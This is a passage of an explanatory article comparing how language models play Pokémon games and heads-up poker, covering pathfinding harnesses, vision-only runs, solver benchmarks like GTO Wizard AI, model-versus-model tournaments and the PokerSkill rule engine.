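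The team rewarded milestones, exploration, money, healing, higher levels and damaging attacks. Every penalty it tried, such as a small one for each step, made the policy settle into safe behaviour and stop progressing. The team was short of computing power, so it trained several small networks and joined them for the race. Reusing one network's training for another helped with little beyond basic walking. Hamburg's system learned this stretch of the game with exact coordinates, so it never had to work out its position from the picture.

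### Finding a route with A*

Anthonys, Deepest and the LLM agent that the organisers provided all used the A* algorithm to find routes. A small invented map shows how the algorithm works. The player can move one square up, down, left or right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | | | | | |
| **b** | start | | wall | | goal |
| **c** | | | wall | | |

A* first tries the square with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of steps taken to reach the square and h is the number of steps from there to the goal if there were no walls. The start scores 0 + 4 = 4. Moving right to b2 scores 1 + 3 = 4, while moving up or down scores 1 + 5 = 6, so the search tries b2 first.

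At b2 the wall blocks the direct route. The remaining neighbours, a2 and c2, both have a total of 2 + 4 = 6. If the search tries c2 first, it reaches a dead end and switches to a2. It then continues through a3, a4 and b4 to the goal, and the total stays at 6. No square left to search has a total below 6, so no route can be shorter.

That guarantee depends on the map being correct. If the program wrongly records a3 as a wall, column 3 becomes a barrier and A* finds no path to the goal. If the map omits the wall at b3, A* returns a four-step path that runs into it. So even an exact planner can look much like a player who can't plan if its map is wrong.

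Anthonys avoided the problem by reading the walkable tiles from the game's memory. The program also divided the game into seven phases with separate prompts, and checked whether the player had stood still for several turns, a sign that it had hit an obstacle.

Deepest had a stricter rule that its pathfinder could use only tiles the agent had already observed. The pathfinder also had to account for one-way ledges and moving characters. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose where to go. It had a guidebook for each milestone, with advice such as picking the water-type Mudkip to beat Roxanne's rock-type Pokémon, and pictures of the buildings it had to find. It could also raise its thinking limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens for difficult decisions.

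The 649 actions are therefore good evidence that an LLM with a guidebook can pick sensible destinations. They provide little evidence about whether it can plan a path, because A* planned the paths, as it did for Anthonys. Among the finishers whose methods Karten and colleagues describe, no LLM had to plan its paths in words.

### Bad eyesight or bad planning?

Models with no harness had to do everything themselves, and they completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered aimlessly, repeated actions that had just failed and got stuck in loops of dialogue. This is the organisers' most direct evidence about prompts alone, but it doesn't separate the possible causes of failure. A model stuck in a conversation doesn't have a route-finding problem, and one that keeps walking into a tree may have planned a good path through a scene it misread.

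Observers of these runs mostly blamed vision. Karten and colleagues quote a community comment that Claude "barely knows what up and down are". They also cite a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on Pokémon Crystal, in which vision errors remained a leading cause of failure even though the newer model reasoned better. Their own list of unsolved problems includes working out where the player is, judging how far an action will move it and recognising the objective, all of which come before searching for a path.

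Other failures involved memory or self-control. Claude models wrote false notes and then followed them for long periods. Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals. GPT models stuck to poor plans for hours or even days. A pathfinder doesn't help with these failures because it only finds a route to the destination the model gives it.

A researcher could easily test route planning by itself by giving a model a correct text map of each area, removing the pathfinder and counting how many more steps the model takes than A*. The competition did not include such a test, so its results don't distinguish weak planning from poor inputs.

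### How much the harness matters

Karten and colleagues compare systems that play Pokémon's adventure games by describing each harness in five parts. *State* is what the model receives about the game, and *tools* are what it can call on. *Memory* is how it keeps information over time, and *feedback* is how it detects whether an action worked. *Fine-tuning* is any training on the task, which none of the systems below had. The descriptions date from about mid-2025, and several of the harnesses have changed since.

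| System | State | Tools | Memory | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Screen, location, walkable tiles, team | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Acts, then observes the result |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Screen, location, team, money, tile colours | Buttons, a map the model builds | List of goals, notepad | Varied |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Screen, positions of objects, tile properties | Code, tools the model writes, pathfinding agent | Notepad, map markers | Varied |
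| General coding agents | Screen, map, team, bag | Buttons, game state, pathfinder | The model's context window | Acts, then observes the result |
| Organisers' agent | Screen, map, team, bag | The same, plus memory and progress summaries | Knowledge base, recent actions | Separate agents check the work |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. The coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) ran the same frontier models as the organisers' agent and also had a pathfinder, but they could not stay coherent over thousands of decisions. They made false assumptions about how far they had got in the story and lost track of the milestones.

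The more likely causes of that failure are memory and feedback, where the two designs differ most. A lack of pathfinding can't explain it. In the organisers' agent, one sub-agent writes an overall plan, another independently checks whether an objective is complete, and a third compares the agent's situation with reference maps when it gets stuck. The two designs differ in all of these at once, so comparing them doesn't show which mattered. When the organisers' agent had access to Pokémon wikis, it sometimes picked up contradictory advice or instructions for a different version of the game, and the organisers removed that access.

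The choice of model also made a large difference within the organisers' harness. Of the five frontier models they ran, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as those of the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 came in between on both time and cost. Some of the difference in time comes from response speed rather than quality of play, since Gemini 3 Flash needed more actions than Gemini 3 Pro and still finished sooner.

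Deepest's result suggests that a good harness can make up for an older model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Deepest finished 20 minutes faster than Gemini 3 Flash's average in the organisers' harness. This compares one competition run with an average, so the exact margin means little. As a rough estimate, the choice of model changed the finishing time several-fold, and whether a model finished depended on the harness.

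That estimate applies to models from 2025, and a harness can become less important as models improve. Full playthroughs give some idea of whether that has happened.

### From Mt. Moon to the Hall of Fame

In streams of LLMs playing whole Pokémon games, the game pauses between actions, so the model has no time limit for thinking. These runs are also much longer than the race to Roxanne and have no common rules. A "step" in one project may be a "turn" or several "actions" in another, so the totals below are poor measures of relative skill.

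David Hershey of Anthropic began Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in 2024. By April 2025, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Claude had failed to finish Pokémon Red in several runs. An earlier Claude model had not left the starting location. The newer one, which could reason at length before acting, needed 35,000 actions for a small part of the game.

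Other models finished sooner, with other harnesses. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in about 406 hours and that GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had completed Crystal, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had between them completed Crystal and Emerald. Every model without a harness had failed at the opening of Emerald, but within months models with harnesses had completed the whole game.

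GPT-5's run is the most direct evidence about spatial planning. According to the organisers' description, its harness listed the colours of tiles and let the model build a map, but had no pathfinder. If that is right, GPT-5 found its own way through every cave and building in Pokémon Red. The run is evidence that the model could plan routes well enough to finish the game, but nobody has published how many of its steps were detours, so it is unclear how efficient those routes were.

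*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* argues that Claude's stream is the best test of progress in the underlying models because rival harnesses give significantly more help.

The claim in *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* is easier to accept for Gemini's harness than for GPT's, because Claude had a pathfinder and GPT did not. But having a tool doesn't prove that a model relied on it. *Research Notes*, which describes runs of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, reports that Claude almost never used the navigation tool after the experimenter turned it on.

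Claude Opus 4.6 got as far as Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, and Claude finished Pokémon Red later in 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* lists changes to the harness for version 4.7, including a tool for zooming in on the screen and a quicker way to run from battles. The model rarely used the zoom tool at the critical points. Fleeing in fewer steps probably helped more, because random battles in Victory Road then took up less of the model's limited context. Without runs of older versions in the new harness, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

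*On getting unstuck* describes gradual improvement rather than a single breakthrough. Claude got better at remembering, spatial reasoning and abandoning a fixed idea, with some help from tools such as saved screenshots. This pattern fits a weakness that training and better software reduce together, and is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on language models' spatial abilities.

### Playing from screenshots alone

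Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, is the strongest evidence that the harness has become less important. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post by Qingze Hu, quotes the company's announcement that Fable 5 "beat FireRed with a minimal, vision-only harness". FireRed is a remake of Red. The model played from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with more tools.

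That setup counts as pure LLM reasoning under the definition used here. It removed both the pathfinder and the list of walkable tiles, so the model had to detect obstacles visually and find a way around them. Vision had looked like the main barrier a year earlier.

Hu accepts the result but questions what produced it, because the model used facts that had not appeared on the screen. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu reports that Fable 5 wrote down "Oak's Parcel", an item the player has to deliver early on, 141 turns before the game showed it. Hu's impression, which was not measured, is that half of the model's fluency came from memorised walkthroughs.

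This kind of memory makes the run weaker evidence of planning over a whole game, since the model already knew the order of events. It matters less for pathfinding, because a walkthrough includes the instruction to take the parcel to Professor Oak but doesn't usually list every step around every tree. The specialists in the Emerald race also had prior knowledge, because they had trained on the route. To reduce the role of recall, Hu also ran Fable 5 for 2,000 turns in Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game from January 2026. Comparing wasted steps there and in FireRed would be a good way to measure how much the model's navigation depends on memory.

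Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes a run closer to the competition. On 7 August 2026, the model made 2,000 decisions in Sapphire, which is set in Hoenn, the same region as Emerald. Hu had removed advice about how many times to press a button and let the model write its own manual. The model played faster than in FireRed, and Hu judged its memory of Hoenn as complete as its memory of FireRed's region.

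The session lasted 7 hours 11 minutes and cost $93.87, or about 13 seconds and five cents per decision. At that pace, a model could make fewer than 190 decisions in the 40 minutes that Heatz took to reach and beat Roxanne. Deepest needed 649 actions with a pathfinder. Even with perfect path planning, Fable 5 would probably take longer than Heatz unless it made decisions faster or did much more with each one.

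### A fast model with a coach

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, picks from options and writes no text, and its main attraction is speed. A developer sends it a description of a situation and a set of questions, and it returns probabilities and a confidence score in about 0.1 to 0.5 seconds (Botmonster Tech, *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how*, 2026). On 27 September 2026, Downing reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev had finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 helping it when it got stuck.

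Downing's headline description of Jev as a "non-LLM engine" can't be confirmed, because TypeSafe has published neither the weights nor a description of the model. Jev reads ordinary language, so its lack of written output doesn't rule out a language model inside. By September, Claude had finished Red and Fable 5 had finished FireRed with much less help, so the headline's claim that Jev succeeded where chatbots had stalled for months also needs qualifying.

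Jev chose from a list prepared by other software and was also given directions. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the developer, Mathiesen, jokes that it "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The joke leads into an advertisement for his employer's product guides, but it matches Downing's account of the coaching. Jev resembles the fast network in Heatz's system from the Emerald race, and a language model again supplied some of the direction.

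According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe's documentation warns that Jev cannot count or do arithmetic. If so, a system can finish Pokémon Red even though the part that chooses its moves can't compute precisely, as long as other parts supply the options and the route.

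## Heads-up poker played from a prompt

Poker, like a Pokémon battle, requires players to estimate probabilities and model their opponent, but it is easier to study. The rules are short, players don't have to build a team, and some programs already play close to an equilibrium, which gives testers a strong opponent to measure against.

In heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, one player starts each hand by putting in half a unit (the small blind), and the other puts in one unit (the big blind). They swap these roles every hand. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards then come face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with more betting after each. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. A player with no bet to match can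 check, which means betting nothing. If nobody folds, the pot goes to whoever can make the better five-card hand from their own cards and the shared ones.

### How a solver plays

In poker, a "solver" is a program that calculates an equilibrium strategy, and "GTO" (game-theory optimal) is the play it recommends. Most solvers use counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies regret matching to every decision in the game.

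A player can't tell apart situations that differ only in the opponent's cards, so the algorithm keeps one set of regrets for all of them. On each pass through the game, it calculates what each available action would have been worth, averaged over the cards the opponent might hold and weighted by how likely the opponent was to reach this point with them. Regret matching then sets the strategy for the next pass.

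The full game has more than 10^164 positions, according to Li and colleagues, too many for any program to visit. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, solved a simplified version in advance. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that calculates its strategy during play with help from neural networks. The program learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play.

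Solvers work with ranges, not only the two cards a player holds. A range is the set of hands a player could hold at a given point, with a probability for each. It starts with all 1,326 possible pairs of cards, and every action changes the probabilities. The opponent sees the player's actions but not the cards, so a strategy has to make sense for the whole range at once.

The last round of betting shows why that requires randomising. Suppose the pot is P and Ana bets B. Her hand is either unbeatable or worthless, and Ben has a middling hand that beats only the worthless ones. If Ben calls, he wins P + B when Ana is bluffing and loses B when she isn't. If a share b of Ana's bets are bluffs, a call gains him on average

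b(P + B) − (1 − b)B

This is zero when b = B/(P + 2B). Ben should always call if Ana bluffs more than that, and always fold if she bluffs less.

A bluff wins P when Ben folds and loses B when he calls. If he calls with probability c, it gains Ana on average

(1 − c)P − cB

which is zero when c = P/(P + B). If Ben calls less often, Ana should bluff with every worthless hand. If he calls more often, she should never bluff.

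For a pot-sized bet, B equals P, so one third of Ana's bets should be bluffs and Ben should call half the time. If she bets half the pot, one quarter of her bets should be bluffs and Ben should call two thirds of the time. Ben's hand is the same each time, so he has to mix calls and folds at random. A player in his position who considers only whether calling is right with this hand will find that calling and folding are equally good, and may then do the same thing every time.

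### Five thousand hands against GTO Wizard AI

Provost and colleagues had more than a dozen LLM configurations each play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The model received the cards, stacks, legal actions and betting history as structured text, and replied with an action and a sentence or two of explanation. It had no odds calculator or other tools, and each hand started afresh with 200 big blinds per player. This setup is close to level 0 help and counts as pure LLM reasoning.

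Over so few hands, luck can easily hide a difference in skill, so the benchmark uses a correction method called AIVAT. Because GTO Wizard AI's strategy is known, AIVAT can score the model against every hand GTO Wizard AI might have held, instead of only the one it did hold. For each card dealt and each action GTO Wizard AI chose at random, AIVAT also compares the model's expected winnings afterwards with the average over everything that could have happened at that point, and subtracts the difference. If the river card raises the model's expected winnings from 10 big blinds to 30, for example, AIVAT subtracts 20. These corrections average zero in the long run, so they remove noise without favouring either side. Provost and colleagues put the reduction in standard deviation at about threefold, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands.

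GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100) over its 5,000 hands, but correcting for luck turns that into a loss of 17.8. Scoring it against the opponent's whole range reduces the win to 5.5. AIVAT then subtracts 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for choices by GTO Wizard AI that happened to favor GPT-5.4.

The scores in the table are adjusted for luck. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April and May 2026 with a similar plain prompt. The true value should be within two standard errors of the score about 95% of the time.

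| Player | bb/100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | −13.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 1.7 |
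| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

Always folding would lose 75 bb/100 to an opponent who always raised, since it gives up half a big blind and a whole big blind on alternate hands. It loses a little less against GTO Wizard AI, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds its own small blind. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as it would have by always folding. GPT-5.3, which is less than three years newer, lost a quarter as much as always folding would.

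GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much with its written reasoning turned off. But beyond some point, more reasoning brought no measurable improvement. With reasoning set one level lower, GPT-5.3 scored −18.2 for little more than a quarter of the cost. Time pressure was a problem for some LLMs in Pokémon but not here, since GPT-5.3 took 446 hours over its 5,000 hands, more than five minutes each.

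GPT-5.4 scored 1.8 bb/100 lower than GPT-5.3. Li and colleagues call this a "scaling paradox" and suggest that deeper reasoning may bring in more considerations than the model can rank. The standard error of the difference is 4.8 bb/100, so the data are too noisy to support either claim.

### Misread cards and predictable ranges

Provost and colleagues also examined the models' explanations and found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, or the reverse. All the LLMs sometimes made this mistake, which often began before the flop and persisted for the rest of the hand. Two cards of the same suit are worth more because they are more likely to make a flush.

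Some mistakes were much cruder. GPT-4 once described a board with three fives as five of a kind. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but misread its cards as a king and a queen, which it called "complete air".

The suit errors may come largely from the way the benchmark writes cards. It writes the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s", while poker players write "Q9s" for a queen and nine of the same suit, with the "s" meaning "suited". In all five examples of suit errors that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade, and the model has dropped the first suit letter and produced the wrong shorthand. If suits were random, the second card would be a spade in all five hands about once in a thousand times. However, the researchers chose the examples, so they may not be representative, and this mix-up can't explain cases where a model took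 suited cards for unsuited ones. Writing out the suits in words would be an easy test. If the errors disappeared, that would indicate that the benchmark's notation had caused them.

Fixing these misreadings would probably not close the gap. Two misread hands in every hundred would account for GPT-5.3's whole loss only if each lost eight big blinds, and mistaking the suits usually loses far less. Provost and colleagues also think these errors explain only part of the gap.

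GPT-5.3 was also too predictable. When GTO Wizard AI raised before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could therefore fold most hands to a re-raise and lose very little. GTO Wizard AI mixes its actions much more, so its choices reveal less about its hand.

Provost and colleagues conclude that LLMs don't seem to consider ranges at all, and instead look for the best action with the hand they hold. The models' explanations are weak evidence for this, because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences. The charts of what each model did with every starting hand are better evidence, because they show models saving their re-raises for their best hands, which a player who thought about its whole range would not do.

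### How far below the specialists?

Provost and colleagues write that all models "remain far below the baseline" set by GTO Wizard AI, and their figures support this. GPT-5.3's loss is more than five standard errors from zero and about three times the 5 bb/100 that they give as a strong professional's usual win rate.

But it is also true of Slumbot, a solver-based champion. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. GPT-5.3 lost to GTO Wizard AI by 3.4 bb/100 less than Slumbot did, and GPT-5.5 by 6.2 less. If the ± is one standard error, as Li and colleagues treat it, neither difference is statistically significant. The best prompted models lose about as much to GTO Wizard AI as Slumbot did.

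That weakens the claim that LLMs can't do the estimation poker demands. Slumbot calculated its strategy by regret minimisation, and *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes it as the strongest available bot that doesn't re-solve parts of the game during play. GTO Wizard AI may also have improved since 2022, in which case the models faced a harder opponent than Slumbot did.

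Two players who lose equally to the same opponent may not be equally good. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock and always playing paper both average zero against the equilibrium strategy, yet paper beats rock every time. Slumbot and GPT-5.3 probably lose for different reasons. Slumbot's simplified game allows only certain bet sizes, so it has to improvise when an opponent bets another amount. GPT-5.3 can interpret any bet size but sometimes responds badly. Slumbot might therefore beat GPT-5.3 comfortably or lose to it.

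A direct match would settle the question, and Slumbot has had a public interface since 2021. But without a correction for luck such as AIVAT, the match would have to be very long. After one trained program played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the uncertainty in its win rate was still ±3.7 bb/100. GPT-5.3 cost 21 cents per hand in the benchmark, so playing that many hands would cost almost $190,000.

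### What GTO Wizard AI leaves unpunished

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is playing an action from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents.

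Ana and Ben's hand shows how a serious weakness can go unnoticed. Suppose the pot is 100, Ana's bets are also 100, and she never bluffs. If Ben plays the equilibrium strategy, he keeps calling half the time. Her strong hands then win 150 on average, which is the pot plus half of another 100. Bluffs would have averaged zero, so even without them she scores the same as a perfect player. But if Ben notices, he can fold every time, and her strong hands win only 100.

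GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its best hands, which is a weakness of this sort. Its loss of 16 bb/100 therefore reflects only some of the flaws in its play, and a shrewd opponent could probably win much more. Yu's tests of search methods in Pokémon exposed a similar weakness that ordinary games had not.

Exploitability is how much a perfect opponent who knew a player's strategy could win against it. In poker, researchers often estimate a lower bound on exploitability with a method called local best response, which requires knowing how the player would act with every hand it might hold. An LLM doesn't provide this information, so a tester would have to give it the same decision with hundreds of different hands, and repeat each prompt several times to see how much the answer varies.

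The benchmark can't measure adaptation either, because GTO Wizard AI has no habits that a model could profitably exploit and the models saw only the current hand. Controlled tests are needed to determine whether LLMs can update their beliefs about an opponent, but matches between LLMs at least give them something to learn from.

### Models against one another

In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added poker to Game Arena, their public site for games between models. Kelly announced the launch event, a three-day knockout tournament for the eight highest-ranked models, with commentary from professional players. A short knockout reveals little about skill in a game with so much luck. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on a much larger competition, in which each pair of ten models played 20,000 hands, for a total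 of 900,000.

The models had no tools, but they had more information than in the GTO Wizard Benchmark. They played in blocks of 100 hands and could see every earlier hand in the block, including both players' private cards. This is level 1 help. The prompt told them to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Both players started each hand with 100 big blinds.

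| Model | bb/100 | Hands played voluntarily | Re-raises against a raise, from the big blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 69% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 55% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 81% | 31% |
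| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model to win more matches than it lost against every opponent. It also came first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), where 17 models played at ten-seat tables, though no model dominated.

All ten models had the same instruction to play an equilibrium strategy, but the last column shows that in the same situation Gemini 3 Pro re-raised 6% of the time and Grok 4 57%. Some of that difference may be deliberate adjustment to opponents, but a gap this large is hard to explain if the models shared even a rough idea of the equilibrium.

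A model can finish with a large total gain without beating most of its opponents. The gains and losses in the table add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini's losses equal about two thirds of everything the six winning models gained. Grok 4 benefited most visibly from those losses. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

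The Annual Computer Poker Competition dealt with this problem by naming two winners in each game, as IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* describes. One was the player with the most chips in total, and the other won a runoff that eliminated players one at a time, based on their losses. A runoff in Game Arena would remove GPT-5 mini early, and Grok 4 would probably fall in the ranking.

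Grok 4's results also show how much a model's ranking depends on its opponents. In Game Arena, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Against GTO Wizard AI, it lost 60.0 bb/100, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 22.3 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.1. The reversal is too large to be chance, but the opponent may not be the only cause, because the two tests also differ in stack size, prompt, memory and perhaps reasoning setting. Still, constant re-raising could work against models that fold too easily and fail against a program that doesn't.

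Success at other games did not predict these results. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating in Game Arena, while Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom at chess but made a profit at poker. If poor calculation were the main obstacle in both games, the rankings would probably be more similar. Differences in training, or in how models handle risk, fit this pattern better.

### Newer models

As of mid-2026, no major LLM had beaten GTO Wizard AI on luck-adjusted scores, according to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*. The available results for models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from Game Arena. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 28 models on almost 30,000 poker matches of 100 hands each, played up to 8 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads with an Elo of 439. GPT-5.6 Sol has 417, GPT-5.5 has 412, Claude Fable 5.1 has 379 and Gemini 3.7 Flash has 377.

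GPT-6 Astra's lead of 27 Elo points over GPT-5.5 means that it should win about 54% of their matches. Luck matters so much over 100 hands that even a large advantage produces modest win rates, so this narrow margin doesn't necessarily mean a small improvement between generations. In the earlier competition, GPT-5.2 won 46.6 bb/100 overall and still lost between 24% and 43% of its matches, depending on the opponent.

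Of these five models, only GPT-5.5 has a published score against GTO Wizard AI in the sources above, a loss of 13.2 bb/100. GPT-6 Astra would probably lose by less, given its Elo lead over GPT-5.5, but the ratings can't show how much less. Game Arena includes no specialist poker program, and a model can win there partly by exploiting other LLMs' mistakes, which a solver doesn't make.

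## Poker with expert rules or a solver added to the model

With plain prompts, every model lost to GTO Wizard AI. Li and colleagues kept the game, the opponent and the models the same and changed the software around the models, so this tests a harness more cleanly than anything in the Pokémon competition. Their system, PokerSkill, puts an expert-written rule engine around the model (level 2 help), without training the model or running a solver during play.

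### One hand, step by step

Li and colleagues print the prompts and GPT-5.5's replies for a hand in which the model held the five and four of clubs in the big blind. The opponent raised to 2.75 big blinds. PokerSkill has tables for 12 situations before the flop, showing how often to raise, call or fold with each hand. It looked up the table for this situation, and the recorded reply was a re-raise to 9 big blinds, with "GTO range table" as the only reason. The opponent called.

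The flop was the seven of spades, six of hearts and jack of clubs, with 18 big blinds in the pot. An ordinary program, the context engine, then classed the hand as a strong draw, because any three or eight would complete a straight. It also recorded that the three shared cards had different suits, and that the model had made the last raise and now had to act first. The engine distinguishes 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting lines.

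The labels determine which advice goes into the prompt. Every prompt after the flop includes the same general principles, plus only those specific passages that match the model's hand, the board and the betting line. For example, the passage on strong draws recommends betting aggressively and lists how large a bet the model can call with such a hand.

PokerSkill also gives each hand an attack budget for betting and raising and a defence budget for calling. Bets use up the budget:

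budget left = starting budget − total weight of the bets so far

Each bet has a weight, based on its size relative to the pot, that is subtracted from the player's attack budget. A bet of a quarter of the pot has a weight of about 0.5, and a bet of three quarters has a weight of about 1. A player who has paired the highest shared card and holds the best possible side card starts with a budget of 3 in an ordinary pot. That is enough for three bets of three quarters of the pot, one in each remaining round. Pairing the second-highest shared card gives a budget of at most 1.8.

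The strong draw had an attack budget of 5. The rules of poker allowed the model to check or bet anything from 1 to 191 big blinds, but PokerSkill listed only one option, a bet of about a quarter of the pot. The model bet 5, and the opponent called. A validator checks that each reply is legal and within the allowed range, and plays the most cautious listed option if it isn't.

The six of clubs on the turn improved the draw, since 15 of the 46 unseen cards would now complete a straight or a flush. The model had about 4.5 of its attack budget left, which was enough to bet, but PokerSkill listed only a check, apparently because the new card had paired the board. Both players checked.

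The river was the nine of hearts, which left GPT-5.5 with a worthless hand. PokerSkill offered a large bluff, a small bet or a check, and GPT-5.5 bluffed 21 into a pot of 28. Its reasoning was that checking would almost always lose, and that the opponent was less likely to have a strong hand after checking the turn.

The model had only one real choice in four decisions, and the advice for worthless hands already favoured large bluffs on the river. Even that choice may not have affected its expected score. If an equilibrium strategy sometimes bluffs with this hand and sometimes checks, both actions have the same expected value against an equilibrium opponent.

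### How much the losses fell

Each model played at least 5,000 hands with PokerSkill. The table gives luck-adjusted results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand).

| Player | Plain prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules only, no LLM | – | −132 ± 19 |

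Ten mbb/hand equal 1 bb/100, so the three models with PokerSkill lost 5.7, 8.0 and 8.7 bb/100. Their losses fell by 49–61%.

Li and colleagues define the ± as one standard error in one place and as a 95% confidence interval in another. On the more cautious reading, that it is one standard error, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are each a little over two standard errors, and the improvement for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. The pooled improvement for the three models is 88 ± 26 mbb/hand, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

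GPT-5.5 provides the best comparison because the same researchers ran it with and without the added help. Opus 4.6 shows the largest gain, but its plain score comes from Provost and colleagues, whose settings may have differed.

GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill still loses to GTO Wizard AI, and the loss is more than two and a half times its standard error. It is also slightly larger than the 5 bb/100 that a strong professional usually wins. A human opponent might win more from PokerSkill than GTO Wizard AI does, because PokerSkill's code is public and anyone can look up which hands it will fold to a bet.

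### The rules without a model

Li and colleagues tested the rules alone by replacing the LLM with a program that always takes the first option on the list. It lost 132 mbb/hand, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and less than either Claude model.

The share of the gain explained by this control varies by model. Opus 4.6 improved by 124 mbb/hand, but it would have gained 72 of that by always taking the first option. Its own choices added the other 52 ± 35, and Opus 4.7's choices added 45 ± 67, so both gains could be luck. GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than the rules alone by 75 ± 28 and better than GPT-5.5 alone by 75 ± 33, so the model must have contributed something the control lacked.

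How much GPT-5.5 contributed is uncertain, because the control always takes the first option, which is an arbitrary choice since PokerSkill doesn't rank its options. On the river in the example hand, the control would bluff every time it had a worthless hand, which is probably too often. A program that chose from the list at random, or followed simple frequencies, might beat the control and account for some of GPT-5.5's advantage. In the example hand, the control would have taken the same actions as GPT-5.5 after the flop, except perhaps for the exact size of its bets.

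Li and colleagues conclude that the rules alone are not a strong strategy. But they call PokerSkill competitive with past champions because it lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did (194 ± 41 mbb/hand). The rules alone also lost less than Slumbot, so they are competitive by the same standard.

The researchers didn't remove PokerSkill's parts one at a time, so the contribution of each is mostly unknown. The validator's fallback can't have mattered much, because it was needed in fewer than 0.1% of hands. Correct labels stop a model from misreading its cards, but if GPT-5.5 misreads as rarely as GPT-5.3 did, preventing those errors explains only a small part of its gain. Most of the improvement probably comes from the tables, the advice and the shortened lists of options.

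### Did the model already know how to play?

Li and colleagues argue that PokerSkill solves the decision-binding problem by tying the right principle to each decision, which "unearths" what the model absorbed from books, forums and solver analysis. GPT-5.5's advantage over the rules alone gives this view some support, because the rules left some choices to the model and it seems to have made them well.

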